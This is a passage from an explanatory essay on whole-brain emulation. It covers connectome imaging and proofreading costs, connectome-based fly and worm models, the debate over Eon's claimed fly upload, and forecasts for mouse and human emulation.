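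Even this is too low, because the slab is so thin that most of its neurons' branches extend beyond it. Zanichelli and colleagues report an estimate of 40 hours to proofread just the nearby part of one axon from the type of mouse neuron that is hardest to trace, which costs $400 at $10 an hour.

The cost of reconstructing a neuron has nonetheless fallen from about $16,500 in today's money for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. These figures slightly overstate progress toward mapping a human brain, because the neurons of small animals are short and simple. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, the full cost would have to fall to roughly $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

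### Four ways to take the pictures

Electron microscopy has produced nearly all existing connectomes. Its greyscale images are sharp but reveal little about which receptors or other proteins a synapse contains.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of using a stronger microscope. Technicians soak a slice in a gel that swells in water, and the gel pulls the tissue apart evenly as it grows. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer together than about 250 nanometres. If the slice grows 16-fold in each direction, the same microscope can separate details that were originally about 16 nanometres apart. The drawback is volume, since a human brain expanded this much would fill almost 5,000 litres.

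Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*. Their method, LICONN, was the first to trace every neuron and synapse in a block of tissue by light microscopy. By staining particular proteins in the same block, they could also tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. Their tracing was about as accurate as tracing from electron microscopy, though people still had to proofread it.

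X-rays pass through pieces of tissue several millimetres thick, so the brain needs far fewer cuts. The SYNAPSE collaboration, which uses about ten synchrotrons (large particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays), plans to image a whole human brain and has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, scanning the brain would take a little over two years. But the scan's voxels are 300 nanometres wide, too coarse to show synapses, and a scan with 10-nanometre voxels would need 27,000 times as many. Other groups have seen single synapses with X-rays, but only in small samples.

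Protein barcoding makes neurons easier to trace. A virus carries genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. Stains then reveal the combination, so a computer can recognise that two distant fragments belong to the same cell even if the section between them is missing. The research organisation E11 Bio combines barcodes with expansion microscopy in a method called PRISM.

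| | Finest detail | Speed | Molecular information | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | Under 10 nm | 3 to 6 mm³ a year per microscope, at 10 nm | Very little | $0.5 million to $10 million per microscope |
| Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | About 20 nm across, 50 nm deep | About 1.3 mm³ a year per microscope | Several proteins at once, about 20 with repeated staining | Runs on a standard light microscope |
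| X-rays | About 30 nm in small samples | 1 mm³ a minute, at 300 nm | Little | Needs time at a synchrotron |
| Barcoding (PRISM) | That of the expansion method it uses | Slower, because of repeated staining | Cell identity, plus other stained proteins | Unproven at scale; should cut proofreading |

A human brain would need far fewer barcodes than it has neurons. With 25 markers, each present or absent, there are 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, possible barcodes, so about 2,400 neurons would share each one. Sharing a barcode matters mainly when the two neurons touch. If a neuron connects to 4,000 others, the chance that at least one of them has its barcode is about 4,000 in 33.5 million, or 1 in 8,400. This would affect roughly 10 million neurons, and their positions could help tell many of them apart.

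This calculation assumes that every neuron gets a barcode and spreads it evenly to the tips of its branches, which nobody has achieved. One of the better viruses that can reach the brain from the bloodstream gets into only 5% to 20% of cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person who wanted a barcoded scan would need the virus treatment before death.

### The arithmetic for a human brain

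A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Each cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels 10 nanometres on a side, so the whole brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones and record up to 200 million voxels a second, allowing for maintenance and sample changes. At that rate, one microscope would record 6.3 × 10¹⁵ voxels a year and take about 190,000 years to scan the brain.

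Finishing in five years would take 38,000 of these microscopes. At $1 million to $20 million each for purchase and maintenance, they would cost between $38 billion and $760 billion. LICONN would need about 890,000 microscope-years at its present speed, but its microscopes are much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues see no reason why the method should stay so slow. Existing light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, collect voxels about 56 times as fast, though at coarser resolution. If they could match LICONN's resolution at that speed, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years.

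Storing the images would be expensive, but it would not prevent whole-brain emulation. At two bytes per voxel, they would take up 2.4 zettabytes, about a seventh of the world's digital storage in 2025. Compression can shrink such images 128-fold, to 19 exabytes, without making them harder to trace. Collecting the data over one year would require moving about 5 trillion bits a second after compression, and Google has built data-centre networks that carry 13,000 trillion.

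The same calculation for a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres gives a projected 80 microscope-years, or 20 microscopes running for four years. Nobody has done this yet. Microscopists have imaged whole mouse brains, but too coarsely to trace every synapse. An American programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* described a new map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,000 neurons, as the largest brain map to date.

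### Proofreading by machine

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and that proofreading the resulting map would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Mapping a mammal's brain therefore depends heavily on how much of the proofreading computers can do.

The largest advance so far is PATHFINDER, which Google released in 2025. It tries many ways of joining fragments, and a neural network trained on the shapes of real neurons rejects implausible results. Its developers reported that people could proofread up to 84 times as much tissue in the same time. Schons puts the resulting speed at about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that speed, one person working full time would need 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 years, to proofread a mouse brain.

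A later result supports that total. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) trained a model on 1,795 verified mouse axons and used it to generate millions of artificial ones. Experts could not tell fragments of these from real ones. Adding the artificial axons to PATHFINDER's training data cut errors by 4.4%, which they estimate would save one person 157 years of proofreading for a mouse brain. If 157 years is 4.4% of the work, the whole job would take about 3,600 years.

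At $10 an hour, that much proofreading would cost about $74 million, or around 1% of the low end of Wellcome's estimate. Proofreading a human brain at the same speed would take 18 billion hours and cost nearly $180 billion. However, PATHFINDER's results come from unusually good images of mouse cortex, and worse images would need more correction.

Other work tests how well AI makes a proofreader's individual decisions. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) compiles 716,485 such decisions by experts on tissue from mice, flies, zebrafish and a human. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this collection to compare specialised networks with general AI models that can read images, on tests where guessing would score 50%.

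A network built for the task scored 94.2% on split errors and 91.1% on merge errors. Two general models given no examples, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 57% and 73% on mouse and fly tissue. Smaller open models matched the specialised network after training on the experts' decisions. The best score on merge errors in human tissue was 77.3% for models trained only on mice and flies.

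Scores above 90% still leave a lot of proofreading to do. The fly connectome took about three million edits, and a 6% error rate would make 180,000 of them wrong. The test also uses places that someone has already picked out, while a real proofreader has to find them. Partial automation still helps in practice. The software in *Autoproof* found 90% of the correct merges with 20% of the usual effort and saved about four years of one person's work on the male fly. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a 33.4% cut in manual proofreading time.

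Schons writes that many experts expect to solve proofreading soon, and on that assumption expects a first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars and a first human one about $100 billion, with later ones several times cheaper. Schons gets the human figure by multiplying the mouse figure by about 1,000, although the human brain is 2,400 times as large by volume. Schons also suggests that the first complete human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, which can only be right if scanning becomes much cheaper by then. AI might help less with that, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be fixed, swollen and stained.

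### From structure to function

A finished wiring diagram only describes dead tissue. To run it, a modeller has to give every synapse a strength and every neuron a threshold, a time constant and the other values its equations need.

A modeller can estimate a synapse's strength by measuring its size in the scan and multiplying by a constant. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Holler and colleagues used living slices of mouse cortex. They made one neuron fire, measured the voltage change in a neuron it connected to, and then found the synapses between the two under an electron microscope. The strength of a connection was proportional to the size of its synapses.

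The study covered only one kind of connection, between pyramidal cells (the cortex's main excitatory neurons) in the upper layers of one area. The constant may differ for other kinds, so somebody would have to measure it for each.

Knowing all the strengths would not be enough either. Suppose two identical neurons excite each other through synapses of strength 0.5. Each fires at a rate r, which depends on its sensitivity g and its background drive b:

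r = g × 0.5 × r + b

Both neurons settle at 20 spikes a second if g is 1 and b is 10, but also if g is 1.6 and b is 4. The wiring and activity are the same in both cases, so neither a scan nor a recording of the resting neurons can show which values are right. But if an experimenter adds 2 to the drive of each neuron, the neurons speed up to 24 spikes a second with the first set of values and to 30 with the second. This is why Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments that stimulate and silence neurons, in addition to recordings.

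Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied the same problem in larger networks in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They built an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for a brain and gave a "student" network the same connections, but not the properties of its individual neurons. They then trained the student to do what the teacher did. The student often learned the task while its neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's, so the connectome had not determined the activity.

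Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons removed most of this freedom. Once the student matched those recordings, its other neurons tended to match the teacher's too. The number of recordings needed depended more on how varied the network's activity was than on how many neurons it had.

This result is encouraging because it suggests that nobody has to record every neuron. A network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million possible connections, but once a connectome supplies those, only 2,000 unknowns remain if each neuron has a sensitivity and a drive. The result is less reassuring for a real brain, where the modeller does not know the right equations and the connectome contains errors. A human brain's activity is also presumably far more varied than that of a network trained on one task.

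Recordings from people are scarce as well. Surgeons can record up to about 100 neurons at once with a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation. Researchers can control single neurons in animals with light, but this requires genetic changes that are not currently an option in a living human brain. Modellers would therefore have to infer nearly all of a human emulation's settings from the scan.

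### Copying without understanding

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, doubts that this kind of inference can work unless scientists first understand what the parts of the brain do. He compares two programs. The first is a giant list of neurons, with the properties and connections of each. The second is a set of learning algorithms that a programmer can read, with a particular person's memories loaded into them from a scan. He thinks only the second is likely to succeed.

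In one of the examples, neurons deep in a mother's brain fire together every few minutes while her baby suckles, releasing a pulse of the hormone oxytocin that makes her milk flow. Researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain, and these cells are unusually easy to study, but it still took decades to build a model in which the pulses arose from the neurons' own properties. The cells turned out to coordinate by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that neurons normally use to receive signals.

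Another example is the aversion people develop to a food that made them sick hours later. A new taste triggers chemical changes lasting three to eight hours in certain neurons, which lets the brain connect the food with the nausea. Researchers who assumed a neuron's behaviour depended only on the last few seconds would be baffled by their data.

Byrnes's main point is that until a bottom-up model reproduces the right behaviour, its builders do not know whether they have measured the right things. If an emulated person talks nonsense, the cause could be any of thousands of components, and someone who does not know what each component does has little idea where to look.

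The economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes, is more optimistic. He argues that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the physical quantities that carry signals should be largely separate from everything else going on in a cell. Artificial ears already restore some hearing on this basis, but they only have to send signals to a working brain, which can learn to interpret them.

Byrnes also suspects that the brain has about as many odd kinds of components as kinds of circuits, so cataloguing neurons and synapses would be no easier than understanding the circuits. Byrnes argues that there are at most a few thousand kinds of circuits, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes. The same limit should apply to the kinds of components, so the catalogue would be long but finite.

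Zanichelli and colleagues propose getting the missing feedback by learning the components in small animals first. In a larval zebrafish, researchers can record most of the brain while the animal behaves, then preserve and scan the same brain. With enough such animals, they could train a program to predict a neuron's settings from its shape, connections and proteins, and check the predictions on neurons left out of the training. If the resulting model behaved wrongly, they could measure something else in another fish. One collaboration has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish and scanned its brain, at a cost of more than $10 million since 2019.

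This answers the objection about feedback better than the one about strange components. Tests on fish can show whether the method works at all, but they can't reveal a type of neuron that only mammals have. Neurons differ between species, and most of those in the worm *C. elegans* probably don't spike. The program would need further training on data from mice, which MICrONS has begun to supply, and from living slices of human cortex removed during surgery. Processes that take hours or days would be the hardest to capture, because recording sessions are short.

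A reader replying to Byrnes proposes avoiding the problem by training one neural network to imitate a mouse from detailed recordings of its behaviour, and a second to predict the first network's settings from brain scans. That might produce a convincing simulation of a mouse with very little neuroscience, but it would not be an emulation.

Byrnes and those who disagree with Byrnes all want a human connectome as the first step, but they differ over what to do with it. Byrnes doubts that people can build a good emulation without understanding how it works, so a good emulation of a fish built without that understanding would be strong evidence against this view.

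### Why the scan destroys the brain

Every method that can map synapses across a brain starts by killing the tissue. Fixation permanently stops all activity, and slicing takes the brain apart. The great advantage of dead tissue is that a laboratory can spend years studying it, whereas activity in a living brain has to be recorded as it happens.

Scanning a living brain in the same detail runs into physical limits. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the signal from a voxel is proportional to its volume, so shrinking voxels from 1 millimetre to 10 nanometres makes the signal 10¹⁵ times weaker. Repeating the measurement reduces the noise only in proportion to the square root of the time spent, so making up the loss would take 10³⁰ times as long, and a scan that now takes one second would last far longer than the age of the universe.

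Light scatters in living tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres, while a human brain is about 140 millimetres wide. X-rays go deeper, but the dose needed rises steeply with resolution, and at the level of synapses it may damage even specially prepared dead samples. Electrodes must be pushed through the tissue they measure. Even an instrument many times better than today's could fall far short of what scanning a whole human brain requires.

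The original brain is destroyed before the copy first runs, so if the model behaves wrongly, nobody can go back and record the living neurons. Technicians can sometimes stain and image stored sections again, but some electron microscopes destroy each layer as they expose the next. Builders would therefore have to use animals and other people's tissue to learn which measurements matter before scanning the brain they wanted to copy.

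## What emulations of small animals can do

Researchers can stimulate or silence a neuron in a small animal, do the same in a model, and compare the responses. Nobody can do this throughout a human brain, so worms, flies and larval fish provide most of the evidence on whether emulation works. Models of these animals reproduce a few behaviours and predict many experimental results, but no model yet does everything its animal does.

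### The worm

Since the first wiring map of *C. elegans* in 1986, researchers have mapped nine more worms, by Schons's count. In 2011 a group of volunteers started OpenWorm, a project to simulate the whole animal cell by cell. They have built software for the worm's nervous system and for a body that moves through simulated fluid, but not a complete working simulation of the animal.

BAAIWorm, which researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, joins compartment models of 136 neurons to a soft body with muscles in a three-dimensional world. The researchers adjusted the connections until the activity of the model's neurons rose and fell together much as it does in recordings of real worms. The model then crawled towards food in zigzags, as real worms do.

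*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) rates BAAIWorm as the most advanced simulation of a whole animal. It adds that BAAIWorm cannot learn, because its synapses are fixed, and does not represent any individual worm. BAAIWorm also omits more than half of the worm's neurons, so it does not meet even the minimal definition of an emulation.

The 1986 map has not led to a full emulation of the worm, partly because it lacks the strengths of the synapses and all the signals that travel outside them. Randi and colleagues' wiring model predicted the worm's activity poorly even with the best-fitting strengths. Recordings of neural activity could supply some of the missing values, but they are hard to get because a crawling worm's head swings sideways by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. According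 to Schons, the best recordings cover about half the neurons in an immobilised worm and less than a third in one that moves freely.

Critics of emulation doubt that anyone could copy the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, since nobody has yet copied the 300 in a worm. Schons replies that the worm is hard to record for reasons that have little to do with the size of its brain. That helps explain the slow progress, but it gives little reason for optimism about humans, whose neurons are even harder to record. Zanichelli and colleagues mention proposals to activate the worm's neurons systematically with light and work out how each one responds to its inputs. If a model built from such data still failed, it would be hard to blame a lack of data.

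### How a fly sees motion

To detect motion, a fly's brain must compare the light at neighbouring points at slightly different times. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled the circuits that do this. They took a detailed wiring map of a small patch and repeated it across 721 columns, each handling one point in the fly's view. The model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1.5 million connections.

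The map gave the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, but not the resting voltage or response time of each cell type, or the strength of a single synapse between one type and another. That left 734 unknown numbers. The researchers showed the model film clips and used deep learning to adjust these numbers until a second, smaller network could estimate the motion in each clip from the model's activity. The second network received only the activity at the present moment, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings of real neurons.

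The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more when light gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. The ten versions' median prediction of this preference was correct for all 32 cell types where it was known. The versions also correctly identified T4 and T5, the earliest cell types in the visual pathway that respond to motion in a particular direction.

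A model with the fly's wiring could be trained to do the task well and still get individual cell types wrong. In real flies, the cell type T4c responds to upward motion. It did so in some of the 50 versions, but in others it responded to downward motion, and in the rest it had no preference. The average errors of these groups on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the versions with T4c backwards did only 0.4% worse than the correct ones. Someone judging the models by performance alone could easily have chosen a wrong one. Measuring T4c in a real fly was enough to rule out the wrong versions, and the remaining ones also matched real flies in two of the cell types that feed into T4c.

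This method needs a task to train on. Motion detection is easy to define, and researchers already knew that these circuits do it. Nobody could define a comparable task for most of the human cortex. The model also leaves out neuromodulators and gap junctions, and covers only one function of the fly's visual system.

### From taste to movement

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled nearly the whole central brain of a fly, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with a voltage v and a synaptic input g:

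dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

The resting voltage V_rest is −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. A neuron spikes when v reaches −45 millivolts. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the program adds 0.275 millivolts to g in each receiving neuron for every synapse from the spiking neuron if the spiking neuron is excitatory, or subtracts the same amount if it is inhibitory.

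If one neuron connects to another through 100 synapses, a single spike raises g by 27.5 millivolts. But g fades quickly, so the receiving neuron's voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts before falling again. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire. Two spikes close together would make it fire, and so would one spike through about 160 synapses.

The 0.275 was the only number that Shiu and colleagues adjusted themselves. Everything else came from the connectome or earlier work. They chose the value so that MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, would fire at about 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second.

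Their experiments then went as follows:

1. Make the sugar-sensing neurons fire at random times, at a chosen average rate.
2. Run the model for one second, 30 times, and record which neurons fire.
3. Stimulate each of the 200 most active neurons to see whether it makes MN9 fire.
4. Silence each of the 200 in turn while the sugar neurons fire, to see whether MN9 slows down.
5. Compare the results with living flies, in which light can switch chosen neurons on or off.

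With the true connection weights, sugar activated MN9 in every run. When the researchers shuffled the weights at random, sugar activated it in only one run out of 100, so the response depends on the fly's wiring.

The model also predicted results that were not yet known. The Ir94e taste neurons respond to low levels of salt, and earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to food. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, except when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would activate the grooming neuron strongly, and recordings confirmed this.

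| Test against living flies | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Cell types known to respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Whether activating each of those types extends the proboscis | 8 of 10 |
| Cell types that flies need in order to respond to sugar | 3 of 5 |
| Cell types predicted to be needed for the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Whether activating each of 106 cell types lifts the proboscis | 101 of 106 |
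| All 164 predictions | 91% |

The 91% accuracy depends heavily on the test with 106 cell types. Only 14 of them moved the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for the other 92. The model identified ten of the 14. Without this test, its overall accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number, no training and identical equations for every neuron.

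Some of the failures have clear causes. Neurons in the model never fire unless something stimulates them, so an inhibitory neuron often has nothing to inhibit. In real flies, the cell type Phantom extends the proboscis, perhaps by silencing another inhibitory cell, but the model did not predict this. It also did not predict the role of a type called Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene in Usnea alone that flies need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. This suggests that Usnea relies on neuropeptides, which the model does not include.

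The predictions also depend on an assumption about glutamate, a transmitter that can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

Even the strongest sugar signal activated just 455 neurons, or 0.4% of the model. The tests therefore cover short pathways from sensation to movement, over one second, in an otherwise inactive brain. A living fly's brain is always active, and the fly's response to sugar depends on whether it is hungry.

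### Eon's fly with a body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats, while a digital brain flickers beside it. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes the fly as a combination of existing models, mainly Shiu and colleagues' brain model and NeuroMechFly, a published virtual body with 87 joints.

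The program alternates between the brain model and the virtual body every 15 milliseconds. If the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. It then runs the brain model and reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. This activity determines which movement the body makes next, and the movement changes what the fly senses.

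| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| When to groom, feed, turn or walk forward | Connectome-based brain model, read through a few chosen neurons |
| How the legs move | Controllers trained beforehand to imitate real flies |
| How strongly a neuron's firing affects a movement | Values that Eon chose by hand |
| Activity in the visual system | Lappalainen and colleagues' model, with little effect on behaviour |
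| Nerve cord, which coordinates the legs in a real fly | Not included |

Eon compares its approach to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. But the comparison also shows that the brain model does little to control the body's movements. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) points out that about 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord turn commands like these into leg movements. It argues that a short script telling the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video.

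Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington used what it called a digital sphinx to demonstrate the problem. The researchers connected a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the connection with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the body the way Eon's was might also make the fly walk.

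The sphinx isn't an exact parallel. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, whereas Eon writes that its controllers learned by imitation and that it set the links to the brain by hand. Eon could test both the script argument and Turaga's by shuffling the connectome, as Shiu and colleagues did. If the virtual fly still groomed when dusty and fed on sugar, the wiring would have no visible effect on its behavior.

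Philip Shiu, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, is now Eon's head of engineering, so he has a professional interest in how people judge the demonstration. He told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and might be better called a digital twin or an embodied model. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, wrote that he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

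The announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, gives 95% accuracy for the earlier model without a body, which matches the 101 correct predictions out of 106 in the proboscis test. The accuracy figures that circulated with the video do not apply to the embodied fly, and Eon's technical account gives no score for it.

New maps could fill the largest gap. The male fly map that Google Research described includes the nerve cord and has 125 million connections. Another map that joins a fly's brain to its cord appeared in Nature in June. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, it shows local circuits spread through the body, which challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally. If so, a model of only the brain lacks some of what determines a fly's behaviour,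 as well as the means to carry it out. Eon lists adding the nerve cord as a useful next step. A model that moved the legs through the fly's own circuits would be a much better test of emulation than one that relies on trained controllers.

### Models trained on recordings

Researchers in much of the recent work on fish, mice and people train programs to predict recorded brain activity. These programs can be useful and accurate without reproducing the circuits that caused the activity.

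The fish version is ZAPBench, a public test released in March 2025. It uses the 70,000-neuron recording of the larval zebrafish whose brain researchers also scanned. During the recording, the fish responded to moving patterns and other scenes. A program receives a stretch of the recording and must forecast every neuron's activity over roughly the next 30 seconds. Its score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between forecast and recorded activity, so lower is better.

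ZAPBench lets researchers compare very different methods on the same data, which the field needs. But the recording takes only about one snapshot a second, so it misses individual spikes, and a program can score well without modelling any synapses. Once researchers finish mapping the same fish's connectome, which Schons expected to happen in 2026, they can check whether knowing the wiring improves the forecasts. Zanichelli and colleagues want future tests to also cover behaviour and responses to deliberate interference. A program that only continues familiar patterns should do badly when researchers silence a group of neurons that was active throughout its training.

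The most successful predictive model is Wang and colleagues' network of the mouse visual cortex. It learned from mice watching videos, but it could also predict responses to other kinds of images, such as moving dots, and needed only a little extra data to adapt to a new mouse. The features it learned for each neuron also helped predict the neuron's anatomical type. But the model does not copy the mouse's wiring, so it cannot show what would happen if a particular synapse were weaker.

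Other mouse models do copy biology. The Allen Institute (2026) mentions one of a column of the visual cortex, with 230,000 neurons, or about 0.3% of those in a mouse's brain. Nobody can yet build a full mouse emulation, because no complete mouse connectome exists.

Stanford University's planned digital twin of the human brain will also learn from recordings. The Transmitter reports that the project will use about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

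The project will use MRI, which measures blood flow and oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which detects the faint magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Both combine the activity of large numbers of neurons, so they won't show individual neurons or synapses for the model to copy. The model might predict how a person's brain will respond to a film or a drug, which would be valuable to medicine. But even perfect predictions would not bring a human emulation much closer, because, as with the Fudan model, matching brain scans would not show that the model's wiring is right.

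### What this implies for larger brains

The fly results are good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about what neurons do. Before 2024, it was reasonable to suspect that a connectome without chemistry or recordings would predict almost nothing. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that wiring predicts activity better in sparsely connected artificial networks, which is a reason for hope about bigger brains. They copied only the wiring of each network and retrained the copy on the same task. The activity of matching neurons in the original and the copy had a correlation of 0.85 when the original had 10% of all possible connections, but only 0.38 when it had 80%. Human brains are far sparser than 10%, since each neuron connects to thousands of others out of billions.

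The evidence doesn't support the suggestion by Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross that, after the fly, emulating a mouse is only a question of scale. The successful predictions concern reflex-like responses that biologists had studied for decades, so the modellers already knew which neurons sense sugar and which ones move the proboscis. For a mouse, learning a maze depends on lasting changes to its synapses, and for a person, planning a holiday depends on activity that circulates for minutes through neurons that are never silent. The fly models contain neither, and they represent hunger, tiredness and mood barely or not at all.

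The case for scaling up would be much stronger if a fish or fly emulation learned from experience, behaved normally for hours and responded correctly when researchers silenced neurons it had not been tuned on. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years, given about $100 million. The Allen Institute gives the same range for zebrafish and flies, but the two estimates are not independent, because its researcher Anton Arkhipov worked with Schons on the 2025 report.

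### When a human emulation might arrive

| Forecast | Mouse | Human | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg (2014) | Not estimated | Even odds by 2064 | Emulation is feasible |
| Survey of neuroscientists (2025) | About 2065 | About 2125 | Respondents' own judgment |
| Schons (2026) | 2030s | Late 2040s | A small-animal emulation succeeds first |

The most explicit forecast comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model runs many imaginary futures with randomly chosen values and counts the results. In each of Sandberg's 100,000 futures, emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is met:

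T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The date when adequate hardware is available depends on how much detail a brain model needs, how fast computers improve, and a computing budget of $1 million to $1 billion. Serious research on scanning starts within 30 years and takes about a decade to succeed. Research on turning a scan into a running model starts at the same time, but how long it takes varies much more.

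If emulation arrives at all, it has a 25% chance of arriving by 2053, a 50% chance by 2064 and a 75% chance by 2080. In the modelled futures where it arrives, the last requirement to be met is hardware in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Computers never become good enough in 20% of all the modelled futures, and counting those as failures lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%.

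In *Computing cost floor soon*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that an early version of the model assumed the cost of computing would reach a permanent minimum by about 2040. Sandberg later used other data and tried a curve without a minimum, and the main conclusions did not change drastically. A bigger weakness now is that the model includes a budget for computers but not for scanning, which could cost far more. Sandberg warns readers not to rely much on the results, because most of the inputs are one person's guesses.

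Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median respondent expected an emulation of *C. elegans* around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. Even the *C. elegans* date is almost 60 years after the worm's wiring diagram was published. The median probability that someone could, in theory, build an emulation from the structure of a preserved brain alone was about 40%. Neuroscientists know better than most people how often brains turn out to be more complicated than expected, but their expertise does not make them good at forecasting technology.

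Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at a cost of about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says that costs could easily be ten times higher, that the mouse could take ten years longer, and that the human could take 20 to 50 years longer, which at the upper end is close to 2100. The human estimate is for a generic brain that combines data from many individuals, not for a copy of a particular person.

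All of these dates could be too late if AI speeds up the research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, in the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers put a similar milestone at 2047, 13 years earlier than the estimate from a survey the year before. Forecasts of emulation that assume human scientists will do most of the work could go out of date just as quickly.

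*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long the work would take if AGI already existed. Experiments to find the rules by which neurons work and change would take 3 to 12 months, since each batch of lab-grown neurons needs time to mature. Testing the whole process on mice would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. These steps mostly have to happen in order, so the total is 7 to 20 months. On this estimate, AGI in 2035 could lead to a human emulation by 2037, a decade before Schons's optimistic date.

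That schedule assumes that somebody pays for thousands of microscopes and the people or robots to run them, and that one or two rounds of mouse tests are enough. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process that much, because its dozens of steps depend on one another. If the first mouse emulation failed because the scan had missed an important molecule, even a very capable AI would have to prepare and scan another mouse, and each round would add weeks or months.

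## Biological tuning, the body and childhood

Parents can produce a working brain without knowing any neuroscience, because evolution, development and the cells themselves tune its synapse strengths and ion channels. The builders of an emulation must either measure the results of this biological tuning or reproduce the processes behind it.

### A genome too small to list the synapses

The human genome has about 3 billion chemical letters. There are four kinds of letter, so each carries two bits, and the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing the target of each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits, a million times what the genome can hold. That list would still omit the strength of each synapse.

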